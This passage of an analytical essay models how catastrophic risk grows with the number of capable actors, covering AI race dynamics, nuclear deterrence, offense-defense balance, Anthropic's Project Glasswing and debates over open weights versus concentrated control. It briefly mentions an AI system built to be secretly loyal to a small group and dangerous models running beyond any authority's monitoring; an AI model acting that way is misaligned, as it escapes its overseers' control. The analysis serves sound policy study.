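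*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the race to artificial general intelligence. The disaster would harm both competitors whoever moved first, so it does not affect their choice between moving first and moving second, and they decide based on their fear of losing. This holds only if a developer thinks its own restraint would barely lower the total risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a team that expects to win has a strong reason to be careful.

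Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives illustrative numbers for how the chance of catastrophe changes with the number of racing labs. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Two labs spend 11% of their computing power on making AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. Three labs spend 50%, and the chance rises to 75%. Four or five labs spend 95%, the most the model allows, and the chance is 81%.

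Gan assumes that the industry's total danger at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of labs, so the increase comes entirely from how the labs behave. Each lab ignores the part of the danger that falls on its rivals, and it gains more from getting ahead when it has more rivals. In another version, each lab adds a fixed danger of its own. Labs may then do less research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five labs. The 75% for three labs is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the percentages are not forecasts.

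In Gan's model, complete openness would end the race. If every lab immediately published what it learned about making AI more capable, none could get ahead. They would slow to the pace they would have chosen together, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%. Real releases are late and incomplete, and they reach foreign rivals, which the model ignores. The catastrophe in the model is a failure to control AI, so the 6% excludes attacks that publication might help people carry out.

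The danger may depend only on how far the most advanced developer has gone. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that will cause a disaster if either crosses an unknown level of technology. The firm that is behind adds no direct risk, because the leader has already passed every level the follower reaches, but it can still increase the risk by pushing the leader to go further. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, and the danger eventually outweighs the profits from going on, both stop at some point. If they find out too slowly, they may keep racing until there is a disaster.

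A developer with a large enough lead has less reason to rush. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* finds that a sufficiently large subsidy for one developer's computing power can make disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can be careful without falling behind. A smaller subsidy can increase the risk by pushing the others to neglect safety. The result assumes that developers want AI mainly to win. If they also gain from having it sooner, even a developer without rivals may hurry.

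### Nuclear weapons and deterrence

Competition raises p as N grows, but deterrence could lower it. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz made this argument about nuclear weapons in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981). He thought war between nuclear states would be so destructive that even a small chance of retaliation would prevent it. He therefore believed that gradual spread would be better than no spread, but that rapid spread would be worse. He counted seven nuclear states after 35 years, including India and Israel, and expected further spread to remain slow.

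Scott Sagan took the opposite side in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, his book-length debate with Waltz. As Stanford FSI's *Arms Control* explains, the pessimists start from the fact that military organisations and civilian bureaucracies control the weapons. Sagan therefore does not have to assume that new nuclear states have irrational leaders. A leader who is thoroughly deterred may still command an organisation that has an accident, misreads a warning or loses a weapon to terrorists.

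Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate unfair because Sagan has to be right only once, while Waltz has to be right every time. This is slightly too hard on Waltz, because imperfect deterrence can still make the world safer if it lowers p by a larger factor than N grows.

Suppose that each nuclear state has a 1% chance per decade of starting a nuclear war, made up of 0.9% for a deliberate attack and 0.1% for an accident. With two such states, the risk is 2% per decade. If the spread of nuclear weapons made every state so cautious that the chance of a deliberate attack fell to 0.1%, each state's total risk would be 0.2%, and ten states would be about as dangerous as two were before. But deterrence doesn't reduce the 0.1% risk of an accident. Even if deliberate attacks became impossible, 20 states would bring the combined risk back to 2%.

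The two sides also stress different harms. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* quotes Waltz's claim that the probability of major war among nuclear states "approaches zero". Suppose nuclear weapons cut the chance of war between two rivals from 20% to 1% per decade but made such a war 100 times as deadly. War would be much rarer, as Waltz claimed, but expected deaths would be five times as high.

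No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but this record does not settle the dispute. By the rule for clean records described earlier, 81 years without use are compatible with a hazard of up to 3.6% a year. Much of the record also comes from a world dominated by two superpowers. Cimbala (2017), in *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century*, argues that theories of rational deterrence leave out important parts of the problem, and doubts that a world of several regional nuclear rivalries would be as manageable as the Cold War.

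Whichever side is right about states, deterrence requires an attacker who fears retaliation and expects to be identified. A government with cities to lose meets these conditions much better than someone who releases a virus anonymously or is willing to die. The case for letting nuclear weapons spread slowly therefore does not apply to technologies that individuals could use.

### Imitation after a first attack

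A first attack may inspire others. If the harm can happen only once, imitating a successful attack adds no risk, because the disaster has already occurred. If the harm can be repeated, imitation increases the number of attacks but doesn't change the chance of at least one. Suppose each attack inspires m further attacks on average. When m is below 1, a first attack leads to an average total of 1/(1 - m) attacks, including the first, which is two if m is 0.5 and ten if m is 0.9. When m is 1 or more, the average total has no limit, and the attacks may continue until there are no more willing imitators or people find a way to stop them.

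Failed attacks can inspire imitators too, and these imitators do affect the chance that a disaster ever happens. Sotos leaves out the psychological effects of near misses. To see how large they could be, suppose one person makes an attempt with a 10% chance of success. Half of all failures inspire nobody, and the other half each inspire two more people to try, with the same chance of success. The chance that somebody eventually succeeds is then 37%. If every failure inspired two more attempts and there were always more people willing to try, a disaster would be certain.

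Nobody can estimate m for engineered pandemics, because nobody is known to have started one deliberately. It is unclear whether a failed attack would encourage others, by showing that people are trying, or discourage them, by showing how hard it is. News of the attack would also alert governments and AI developers. If they closed access quickly, many would-be imitators would lose the means to act. But if the first attacker had used a downloaded model, imitators could still use the same one.

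## When one actor is not enough

The at-least-one formula assumes that a single success is enough to cause the catastrophe. This assumption fits a virus that can spread around the world from one release, but not a campaign of attacks that overwhelms a country's hospitals only if several of them succeed. If a catastrophe requires k separate successes, its probability is the chance of at least k successes.

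### The chance of at least k successes

The chance that exactly j of N independent actors succeed is C(N, j) p^j (1 - p)^(N-j), where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j actors from N. To find the chance of at least k successes, add up this expression for every j from 0 to k - 1 and subtract the total from 1. For k = 1 this gives the at-least-one formula, and for k = 2 it gives

P(at least two) = 1 - (1 - p)^N - Np(1 - p)^(N-1).

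With 1,000 actors and a p of 0.001, there is a 37% chance that nobody succeeds, a 37% chance that exactly one actor does, and a 26% chance that two or more do. The table uses the same p throughout.

| Capable actors (N) | At least 1 success | At least 2 | At least 3 | At least 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.5% | 0.015% | below 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% | 8% | 0.4% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 80% | 58% | 18% |
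| 10,000 | above 99.9% | above 99.9% | 99.7% | 97% |

With a higher k, it takes more actors to make catastrophe likely, but the danger remains. If we divide the actors into k equal groups, each group becomes almost certain to contain at least one success as N grows, so at least k successes become almost certain too. At this p, the chance of catastrophe passes 50% at 693 actors if one success is enough, about 1,680 if it takes two, and about 2,670 if it takes three.

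While Np is small, the chance of at least k successes is roughly (Np)^k / k!. For k above 1, this chance starts much lower than the chance of at least one success but grows faster as N increases. Going from 100 actors to 200 nearly doubles the chance of at least one success, nearly quadruples the chance of at least two, and makes at least three 7.5 times as likely.

The successes may also have to come close together. Hospitals that could handle two attacks six months apart might not cope with two in a week. If successes fall at random times, the chance that two occur within a week of each other during the year is about 1.8%, compared with 26% for two at any time that year.

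It is easy to set k too high. A terrorist cell whose members plan together is one capable actor, whatever its size. And if one person can automate the work, k actions may not require k actors. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that running more copies of a program often costs little. If AI agents let each of the 1,000 actors carry out all three necessary attacks, and p stays at 0.001, the chance of catastrophe rises from 8% back to 63%.

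### Total harm or the chance of one event

For many harms there is no threshold at all. Each fraud or theft does its own limited damage, and the damage adds up. The useful quantity is then

expected harm = N × p × h,

where h is the average harm per event. (If actors can succeed more than once, p becomes the average number of successes per actor.)

Cybercrime shows how little the at-least-one formula adds in such cases. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that cybercrime might cost the world around $500 billion a year, although the figure is hard to estimate. The chance of at least one successful attack this year is effectively 100%. If the number of capable criminals rose by 10% and nothing else changed, that chance would barely change, but the yearly cost would rise by about $50 billion. The total is also fairly predictable when events are numerous and independent. If an average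 of 10,000 attacks succeed each year, the number typically varies by only about 100.

An engineered pandemic is different because the pathogen spreads on its own. One release could reach nearly everyone, so preventing the first matters far more than counting how many might follow. When the expected number of releases, Np, is small, it also nearly equals the chance of at least one release.

The most extreme case may be mirror life. Amodei discusses it as a danger that AI much more capable than today's might bring closer. The molecules of mirror organisms would be mirror images of those in existing life. Existing enzymes might be unable to break them down, so mirror bacteria could spread unchecked and, in the worst case, destroy all life on Earth. According to a report that accompanied a warning from scientists in 2024, people could plausibly create such bacteria within one to a few decades.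 If one release destroyed all life, a second would add no further harm, so the at-least-one formula fits this case exactly.

Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, lie somewhere in the middle. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, that worms have caused billions of dollars in damage. A worm can spread widely from one release, as a biological virus can, but people can disconnect machines, repair them and restore lost data.

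| Harm | What limits a single event | Most useful measure |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Each victim loses a limited amount | Expected harm |
| Ransomware at one hospital | Most of the damage stays in one organisation | Expected harm |
| Nerve gas | The chemical does not reproduce | Expected harm |
| Simultaneous attacks on many hospitals | Spare capacity, until it runs out | Chance of at least k |
| Computer worm | Repairs, and differences between systems | Both expected harm and the chance of at least one |
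| Engineered pandemic | Immunity and the public health response | Chance of at least one |
| Mirror bacteria | Possibly nothing | Chance of at least one |

Nerve gas belongs near the top even though people call it a weapon of mass destruction. Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack killed 14 people in a crowded subway. A larger attack would need more nerve gas and better delivery, whereas a contagious virus replicates on its own.

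A single kind of attack can call for both calculations. If 10,000 cyberattacks succeed each year, and each has a one in a million chance of causing a worldwide failure of some essential service, the at-least-one formula gives a 1% chance of such a failure per year. Expected harm is still the right measure for the ordinary damage. Looking only at the average attack would miss the 1% chance of a worldwide failure, but treating every attack as a potential catastrophe would exaggerate the danger.

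### Defenders can use the same tools

So far p has been independent of how many people have access to a technology. But defenders gain access as well as attackers, and p depends on both. If the number of attackers rises from 1,000 to 10,000 while the chance that an attack gets through falls from 10% to 0.5%, the number of successful attacks falls from 100 to 50, and wider access will have made people safer.

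Garfinkel and Dafoe ask when this is likely to happen. They find that when an attacker and a defender both invest more, the extra investment often helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

Their model of hacking concerns zero-days, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the software's developers and users do not. Call the total number of flaws V. The attacker puts in enough effort to find A of them, and the defender enough to find D. If the two sides search independently, the defender misses a share 1 - D/V of whatever the attacker finds, so

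expected zero-days = A × (1 - D/V),

as long as neither A nor D exceeds V. When both sides make the same small effort, they seldom find the same flaws, and the attacker keeps nearly everything it finds. As both efforts grow, the defender finds and closes more and more of the attacker's flaws. A defender who finds all of them leaves the attacker with nothing.

Ground invasions follow the same pattern. A small army cannot cover a long border, so an attacker can concentrate its forces on a gap. A larger army can hold the whole border, and the defender's advantage of fighting from cover then matters most. France built the Maginot Line along only part of its eastern border, and Germany went around it in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the defence would plausibly have done notably better with twice the resources on both sides.

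The pattern does not hold everywhere. When a ship fires interceptors at incoming missiles, each interceptor has some chance of missing, so if both sides fire more, more missiles get through. The table compares software that has ten flaws with a ship that fires one interceptor at each missile, stops 90% of them, and is hit by the rest.

| Flaws found, or missiles fired, by each side | Expected zero-days | Missiles that hit the ship |
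|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.0 |

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough for the defender to win in the end. Full protection at any one point must stop an attack there, and the defender must be able to fully protect every point. The attacker must have gaps to exploit until then, and the attack as a whole must fail if it fails at every point. Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition, because interceptors would get in one another's way if a ship filled the sky with them. Swarms of defending drones might meet it, since drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn.

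For AI that finds software flaws, the short-term effect is unclear. More effort on both sides favours attackers at first. But automated tools may tend to find the same flaws whoever uses them, and this overlap helps defenders.

### When the defender has to be almost perfect

The number of attackers matters less as the defence becomes more complete. If software has 1,000 flaws and 100 attackers each independently find a random 1% of them, together they find about 634, by the at-least-one formula applied to each flaw. If defenders have already fixed 99% of the flaws, ten remain and the attackers find about six.

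This is a large improvement when harms add up, since six flaws do far less damage than 634. It barely helps when one flaw is enough to cause the harm, because the chance that the attackers find at least one of the remaining ten is still above 99.9%. Garfinkel and Dafoe's result is therefore more reassuring about theft and espionage than about a system where a single break-in would be catastrophic.

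The model also assumes that a flaw stops mattering as soon as the defender finds it, and that nobody introduces new flaws. In reality somebody has to write a fix, distribute it and get users to install it. Attackers can use that delay, as with GLM-5.3's exploits for Firefox. Even when both sides have equal access to a new tool, attackers can adopt it at once, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, whereas a hospital may have to find money and staff first.

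### Why biology may favour attackers

Amodei thinks defenders have at least some hope of keeping up with AI-led cyberattacks if they invest properly, but he is much less hopeful about biology. A pathogen spreads by itself, while a defence requires people to detect it, develop vaccines and treatments, and get them to huge numbers of people. Unless the response is extremely fast, much of the damage happens before it takes effect. If cases double every four days, starting the response four weeks late means 128 times as many cases to deal with.

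Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to future work, but their conditions help explain why pathogens are hard to defend against. A vaccine protects only against particular pathogens, so an attacker can choose one for which no vaccine exists, and no realistic number of vaccines would cover every possibility.

Some defences do not depend on knowing the pathogen. Amodei mentions better protective equipment and research on air purification, including a type of ultraviolet light that disinfects air. Such defences can stop an outbreak without protecting everybody. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, blocking more than two thirds of transmission would make the outbreak shrink. A society that had already installed such protection could be safe against many pathogens, however many people could make them.

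Amodei accepts that technology might eventually shift the balance towards defence. For now, he expects little from defences that respond to an attack and would rely mainly on prevention. His argument that attackers have the advantage is convincing if the world waits for an outbreak before reacting, but weaker if protection is already in place.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. It said the model could outperform all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It also expected similar capabilities to spread soon, possibly to actors who would not deploy them safely. Under Project Glasswing, it gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.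 Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, Anthropic was trying to raise D before A could catch up. If there are ten flaws and each side can find five, attackers can expect 2.5 zero-days. If defenders can find eight while attackers can still find only five, attackers can expect one.

Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Developers had fixed both before the announcement.

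An outside assessment, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, also found significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. The journalist Quinn emphasised that the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems. This matters for estimating p, because a model that defeats only neglected systems mostly threatens organisations that were already vulnerable.

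Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and distinguished finding flaws from exploiting them. On a combined index of about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead.

The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. This could reflect a better model, but the project also paid for much more searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software that people had already examined with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage here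 lies more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. Both save human time, which may be the resource defenders lack most.

If so, much of the benefit to defenders came from the money and attention that accompanied the model, which suggests that they could have found many of these flaws earlier with the models they already had. Attackers would gain more from the model itself, since its clearest advance was in exploitation. That supports Anthropic's decision to restrict it at first.

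### How long the head start lasts

Some closed models were close to Mythos Preview from the beginning, which limited Anthropic's head start. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as an early version of Mythos Preview, though clearly weaker than the version that went to Anthropic's partners. The launch of GPT-5.5 did not lead to a catastrophe, which is mildly reassuring, but a few weeks without a disaster can rule out only very high risks.

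Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag of open-weight models at six to seven months. At that lag, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would have arrived in October or November 2026. But Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind the older trend, they will take 13 to 14 months to match it, until about the middle of 2027. The head start over users of open-weight models is therefore between half a year and a little over a year.

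Anthropic says securing the world's critical software might take years. The head start is shorter than that, so it helps most if defenders first fix the flaws that could do the most damage. In October 2026 Anthropic moved the project's members into a wider programme with three levels of access, which lets qualifying security professionals use its most capable models with fewer restrictions.

The same month brought a wave of disclosures of critical flaws that people called "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, says this was when AI's cyber risks started to materialise. Lambert's best guess is that it also brought more people and money into fixing software, and that the strain on emergency responders seems to be a sign that the system is working. The number of known flaws has been rising exponentially, and Lambert expects it to take a long time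 to level off.

A rising number of disclosures is not enough to establish whether attackers or defenders are winning. A defender may have found the disclosed flaw first, or attackers may have known about it for months. Under Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, both kinds of discovery would rise during the early period, when extra effort still favours attackers. The number of successful attacks and the damage they do would be better evidence.

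### The case for resilience

Some researchers think society should plan for everybody having access to capable models. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect such models to remain widely available. They want many kinds of defence, centred on resilience, which they call the most neglected kind today. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued that governing AI by modifying models and controlling access was not enough, and proposed a three-step cycle through which society could adapt.

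In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan define resilience as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. Resilience lowers p or h for every attacker at once, including those who use a downloaded model, and it works even if nobody knows how large N is. Keeping capabilities scarce depends on a single chokepoint, and they think it can gain at most a few months.

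Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence comes from computer security. Programs that find flaws automatically have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders used them too, and had better access to their own systems than attackers did. Software became safer, and governments did not have to restrict computers or the internet. They admit that the transition was painful. For a time attackers had the advantage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

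They call Project Glasswing important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies also need help. For biology, they propose stricter screening of DNA orders, tracking access to dangerous materials, and paying trusted experts to look for gaps by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI. These measures act on the later steps of an attack, so they work whether or not the attacker used AI.

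The record of computer security is good evidence about harms that come as many limited attacks, which society can suffer and learn from, but poor evidence about pandemics. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) argues that layered defences against AI-enabled biological weapons must exist before such weapons are "demonstrably effective". Scientists have recently shown that AI can help produce new viruses, but Guerra thinks there is still time.

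To see how much the timing matters, suppose a set of defences would prevent 90% of successful attacks. The table compares ten years of cyberattacks, at 100 a year without the defences, with ten years of a 1% yearly chance of an engineered pandemic.

| When the defences are in place | Successful cyberattacks in ten years | Chance of at least one pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 100 | 1.0% |
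| After one year | 190 | 1.9% |
| After five years | 550 | 5.4% |
| Only after the first success | About 100 | 9.6% |
| Never | 1,000 | 9.6% |

Waiting for the first successful cyberattack before building defences loses almost nothing, because that attack comes within days. But defences built only after the first pandemic are too late to protect anyone from it.

Kapoor and Narayanan also want governments to start on the biological measures now. They differ from Amodei mainly over how far society can rely on resilience. Amodei supports DNA screening, but as a complement to safeguards on AI models, not a substitute.

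The defences may also not be built in time. Resilience requires legislatures, agencies, companies and local services to act together, and Kapoor and Narayanan describe the US government's record on this as underwhelming. In computer security, a slow government can still learn from each year's losses, but it has to fund protection against a pandemic before there is an attack to justify the spending.

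## What the model says about restricting access to AI

If defences may not be ready in time, the obvious alternative is to keep dangerous capabilities scarce. The at-least-one formula seems to support this, because the risk rises with N. But the case for keeping a capability in few hands also needs several premises that the formula does not supply:

- A single capable actor could cause a catastrophe.
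- Wide access to the AI model would make many more people capable, and some of them might use the capability.
- Restriction would stop those people from becoming capable by another route.
- Wide access would not help defenders enough to offset the extra attackers.
- The people who keep control are less dangerous than the people they keep out.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) relies mainly on the first two. If an AI system had expert-level skill in virology, publishing its weights could let people without expertise engineer catastrophic weapons. The paper therefore calls it irresponsible to publish models that can create weapons of mass destruction, though it accepts that open weights in general have clear benefits.

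### When cutting N lowers the risk

In the earlier example with p at 0.001, cutting the number of actors from 1,000 to 500 lowers the risk from 63% to 39%. With p at 0.01, the risk stays above 99% after the same cut.

| p | Np with 1,000 actors | Risk with 1,000 actors | Risk with 500 actors | Most actors that keep the risk below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 1,053 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 63% | 39% | 105 |
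| 0.01 | 10 | above 99.99% | 99.3% | 10 |

Restriction works best when Np is near or below one. When Np is well below one, halving N roughly halves the risk. Halving N lowers the risk by the most percentage points when Np is about 1.4, where the risk falls from 75% to 50%. When Np is 10, only a drastic cut in N reduces the risk much.

Timing matters because a restriction imposed before a capability has spread only has to stop people from acquiring it. Afterwards, somebody would have to take it away from nearly everyone who has it, which is close to impossible with published weights. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, says a catastrophically dangerous model could very likely run on computers that no authority monitors.

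### Which actors a restriction removes

The table assumes that all actors have the same p. Suppose instead that ten of the 1,000 actors have a p of 0.1 and the other 990 have a p of 0.0001. The risk is then 68%. Removing the ten dangerous actors lowers it to 9%, while removing 500 of the others lowers it only to 67%.

Restrictions can easily miss the most dangerous actors, who may have other ways to get what they want. In Commey's model, a sophisticated adversary, such as a state agency or a criminal organisation, needs 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for a model that its developer withholds. Defenders need 1.43 years. After one year, the adversary has a 61% chance of having a substitute and a defender only 50%, so withholding the model has held defenders back more. (These rates are assumptions, not measurements.)

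Opportunistic attackers with little skill or money have almost no other way to become capable of causing a catastrophe, so releasing an AI model would give them nearly its full benefit. Restricting access therefore does most to keep out this group, which is also the most likely to increase N, the number of capable actors, by a large factor.

A restriction achieves less if a close substitute is already public. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports a comparison OpenAI made before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. On questions about the practical knowledge behind biological risks, the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, so keeping the closed model's weights private can't have kept this knowledge from many people.

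Chinese labs are now the global default for open-weight AI, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, so American limits on publishing weights might barely change N.

### Applying the formula to those who keep control

The people who keep control of a capability could abuse it too. Let M be the number of controllers, meaning the companies, governments or people who still have access, and let q be the probability that a given controller abuses it within the same period. Abuse could be a military attack, mass repression or a coup. If the controllers are independent, the chance that at least one of them abuses the capability is 1 - (1 - q)^M. Restriction is then worthwhile if

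harm from misuse × [1 - (1 - p)^N] > harm from abuse × [1 - (1 - q)^M].

The left side is the expected harm with wide access, and the right side is the expected harm with restricted access. This comparison assumes that restriction ends all misuse and that wide access prevents all abuse by controllers. In practice, both risks would remain under either policy, and restriction would have other costs, such as lost research.

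While both probabilities are small, the two sides are about equal when

q/p = (N/M) × (harm from misuse / harm from abuse).

Suppose, for illustration, that wide access would make 1,000 people capable, each with a 0.01% chance of misusing AI (p), and that restricted access would leave five controllers, each with some chance of abusing it (q). Wide access then carries a 9.5% risk of misuse. If misuse and abuse are equally harmful, the two policies have the same expected harm when q is 2.0%, or about 200 times p. If abuse is twice as harmful, perhaps because a dictatorship with advanced AI could become permanent, they have the same expected harm when q is just under 1%.

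Restriction might therefore be worthwhile even if each controller is far more dangerous than the average person with access, because there are so few controllers. But q could easily be hundreds of times p, because a government or company may gain money or power by abusing AI, whereas somebody who releases a virus usually gains nothing.

### Why the smallest number may not be the safest

If q were the same for any number of controllers, M, then under the formula fewer controllers would always be better, and a single controller would be best. The case against concentration depends on q rising as M falls.

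Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives several reasons to expect that moving all Western work on artificial general intelligence into one project would concentrate power. If the project had no rivals, fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing, such as building a system secretly loyal to a small group. The project would have no competitive reason to sell its best systems, so it could keep them to itself. It would also probably work more closely with the US government, which would leave fewer independent centres of power. Rules could limit what the project did, but it is easier for a government to drop a rule than to create a competitor.

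The table shows how this could make an intermediate number of controllers the safest. The illustrative values of q fall steeply at first, because the first few rivals add a lot of scrutiny, and then level off. The last column gives the q at which restriction breaks even with the 9.5% risk of misuse from the previous example, if both harms are equal.

| Controllers (M) | Assumed q | Chance that at least one abuses control | Break-even q |
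|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 5% | 9.8% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 2% | 5.9% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 1% | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 7.7% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 0.7% | 13% | 0.5% |

With these values, restricting access to five controllers is about half as risky as wide access. Restricting it to one controller or to 20 is riskier than wide access, and restricting it to two is only slightly riskier. The best number of controllers depends on q, which nobody has measured.

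Additional controllers bring other risks. They may race one another and neglect safety, and they give thieves more targets. If each of five projects has a 5% chance of having its weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft is 23%. A single project would probably be harder to steal from, but Forethought expects it might provoke earlier and more serious attacks.

Forethought calls the question very unclear, but its best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good by concentrating power. It doubts that the danger of spreading destructive technologies outweighs the danger of concentrated power, but has not modelled the comparison. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe, and that the consequences depend on accountability and institutional limits.

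Five companies may amount to a single controller if they must all obey one government. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that the restriction was one reason the British government began assessing the consequences of losing access to leading models. The restriction showed that one government could cut off users in other countries, though it was not necessarily an abuse.

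### When coordination strengthens the powerful

Bostrom and colleagues have a related concern about their own remedy for the unilateralist's curse. If groups become better at acting together, those that are already powerful may gain the most. Their example is a cartel of mafia bosses that any one boss can destroy by withdrawing. Society may be better off if each boss leaves as soon as it suits him, whatever the others think.

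The principle of conformity applies only to people who seek the common good, so it gives mafia bosses no reason to cooperate. But powerful groups often believe they serve the common good, and outsiders cannot easily check whether they do. If five AI developers shared their safety tests and decided together what to release, they would make fewer honest mistakes. They might also find it easier to exclude newcomers or hide one another's failures. Better coordination can therefore lower the risk of misjudgement while raising q.

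Whistleblowers like Ellsberg are one of the few checks on such a group, and a habit of deferring to colleagues would weaken that check. One remedy is to limit what developers coordinate on. For instance, they could share evidence about dangerous capabilities without agreeing on prices or on who may enter the market.

### The open-weights letter and Amodei's reply

Both sides of the comparison came up in a public dispute in July 2026. After Kimi K3 launched, the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese labs accused of distilling American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Twenty-five companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on 24 July. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence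 after its own Fable 5 ban*, reports that OpenAI, Google and SpaceX signed over the following weekend. A later version of the letter lists more than 200 signatories.

The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose a ban because they think defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that a model becomes safer when many people can examine it. They add that closed models are also dangerous because attackers can breach them, outsiders may not notice when they fail, and relying on a few creates "single points of failure". They want safeguards tied to harms that have already occurred, but such safeguards would come too late for an engineered pandemic.

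In a post on Anthropic's website, Amodei replied that he opposed a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. US officials were reportedly considering barring American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei pointed out that this would not stop attacks, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. In the formula, barring these companies would remove many actors whose p is close to zero.

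He asked instead for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. He also wants to keep advanced chips out of China and stop large-scale distillation. He mainly fears that authoritarian governments will use powerful AI to repress their people or gain permanent military superiority. This concern is about q and applies even to a model that nobody publishes.

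The two sides agree on some points, including that open weights widen access and give customers more control. The table shows their positions on three premises of the case for restriction.

| Premise | The signatories | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Wide access helps attackers at least as much as defenders | Dispute it | Thinks it at least as likely as the opposite, and wants tests to settle it |
| Restriction keeps out dangerous actors | Warn that it could drive innovation overseas | Disputes it for a ban on use by American businesses, but thinks chip controls would help |
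| Those who keep control are safe enough | Dispute it for a small number of closed providers | Disputes it for authoritarian governments |

The signatories and Amodei disagree most directly about defenders. The signatories draw on experience with open-source software, where outsiders can find a flaw and developers can fix it. Amodei's main counterexample is biology, where he expects attackers to have the advantage. Both could be right about their own examples, which is a reason to decide whether to restrict access separately for each capability.

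In his reply, Amodei does not consider whether American companies, including his own, might abuse their control. Kahn reports that Amodei addressed part of this question in August, when he accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power because it needs so much computing power. Amodei thought open-weight models only partly solve this, since they need computing power too. He also said that Anthropic favours rules that exempt smaller companies or less capable models.

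David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described the disagreement as between people who think advanced AI is "too powerful to distribute" and those who think it is "too powerful to centralize". Both views could be true. Misuse and abuse are compared because avoiding one may increase the other.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in closed models, and many of the signatories have one in open models, because they sell chips or computing services, or build products on open models.

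In September, OpenAI, which had signed the letter, asked Congress to require tests based on a model's capabilities, including evaluation before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Amodei had proposed something similar. A draft Senate bill would go further by letting the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That power could keep N down, but it would also give one government more control over what everybody may use.

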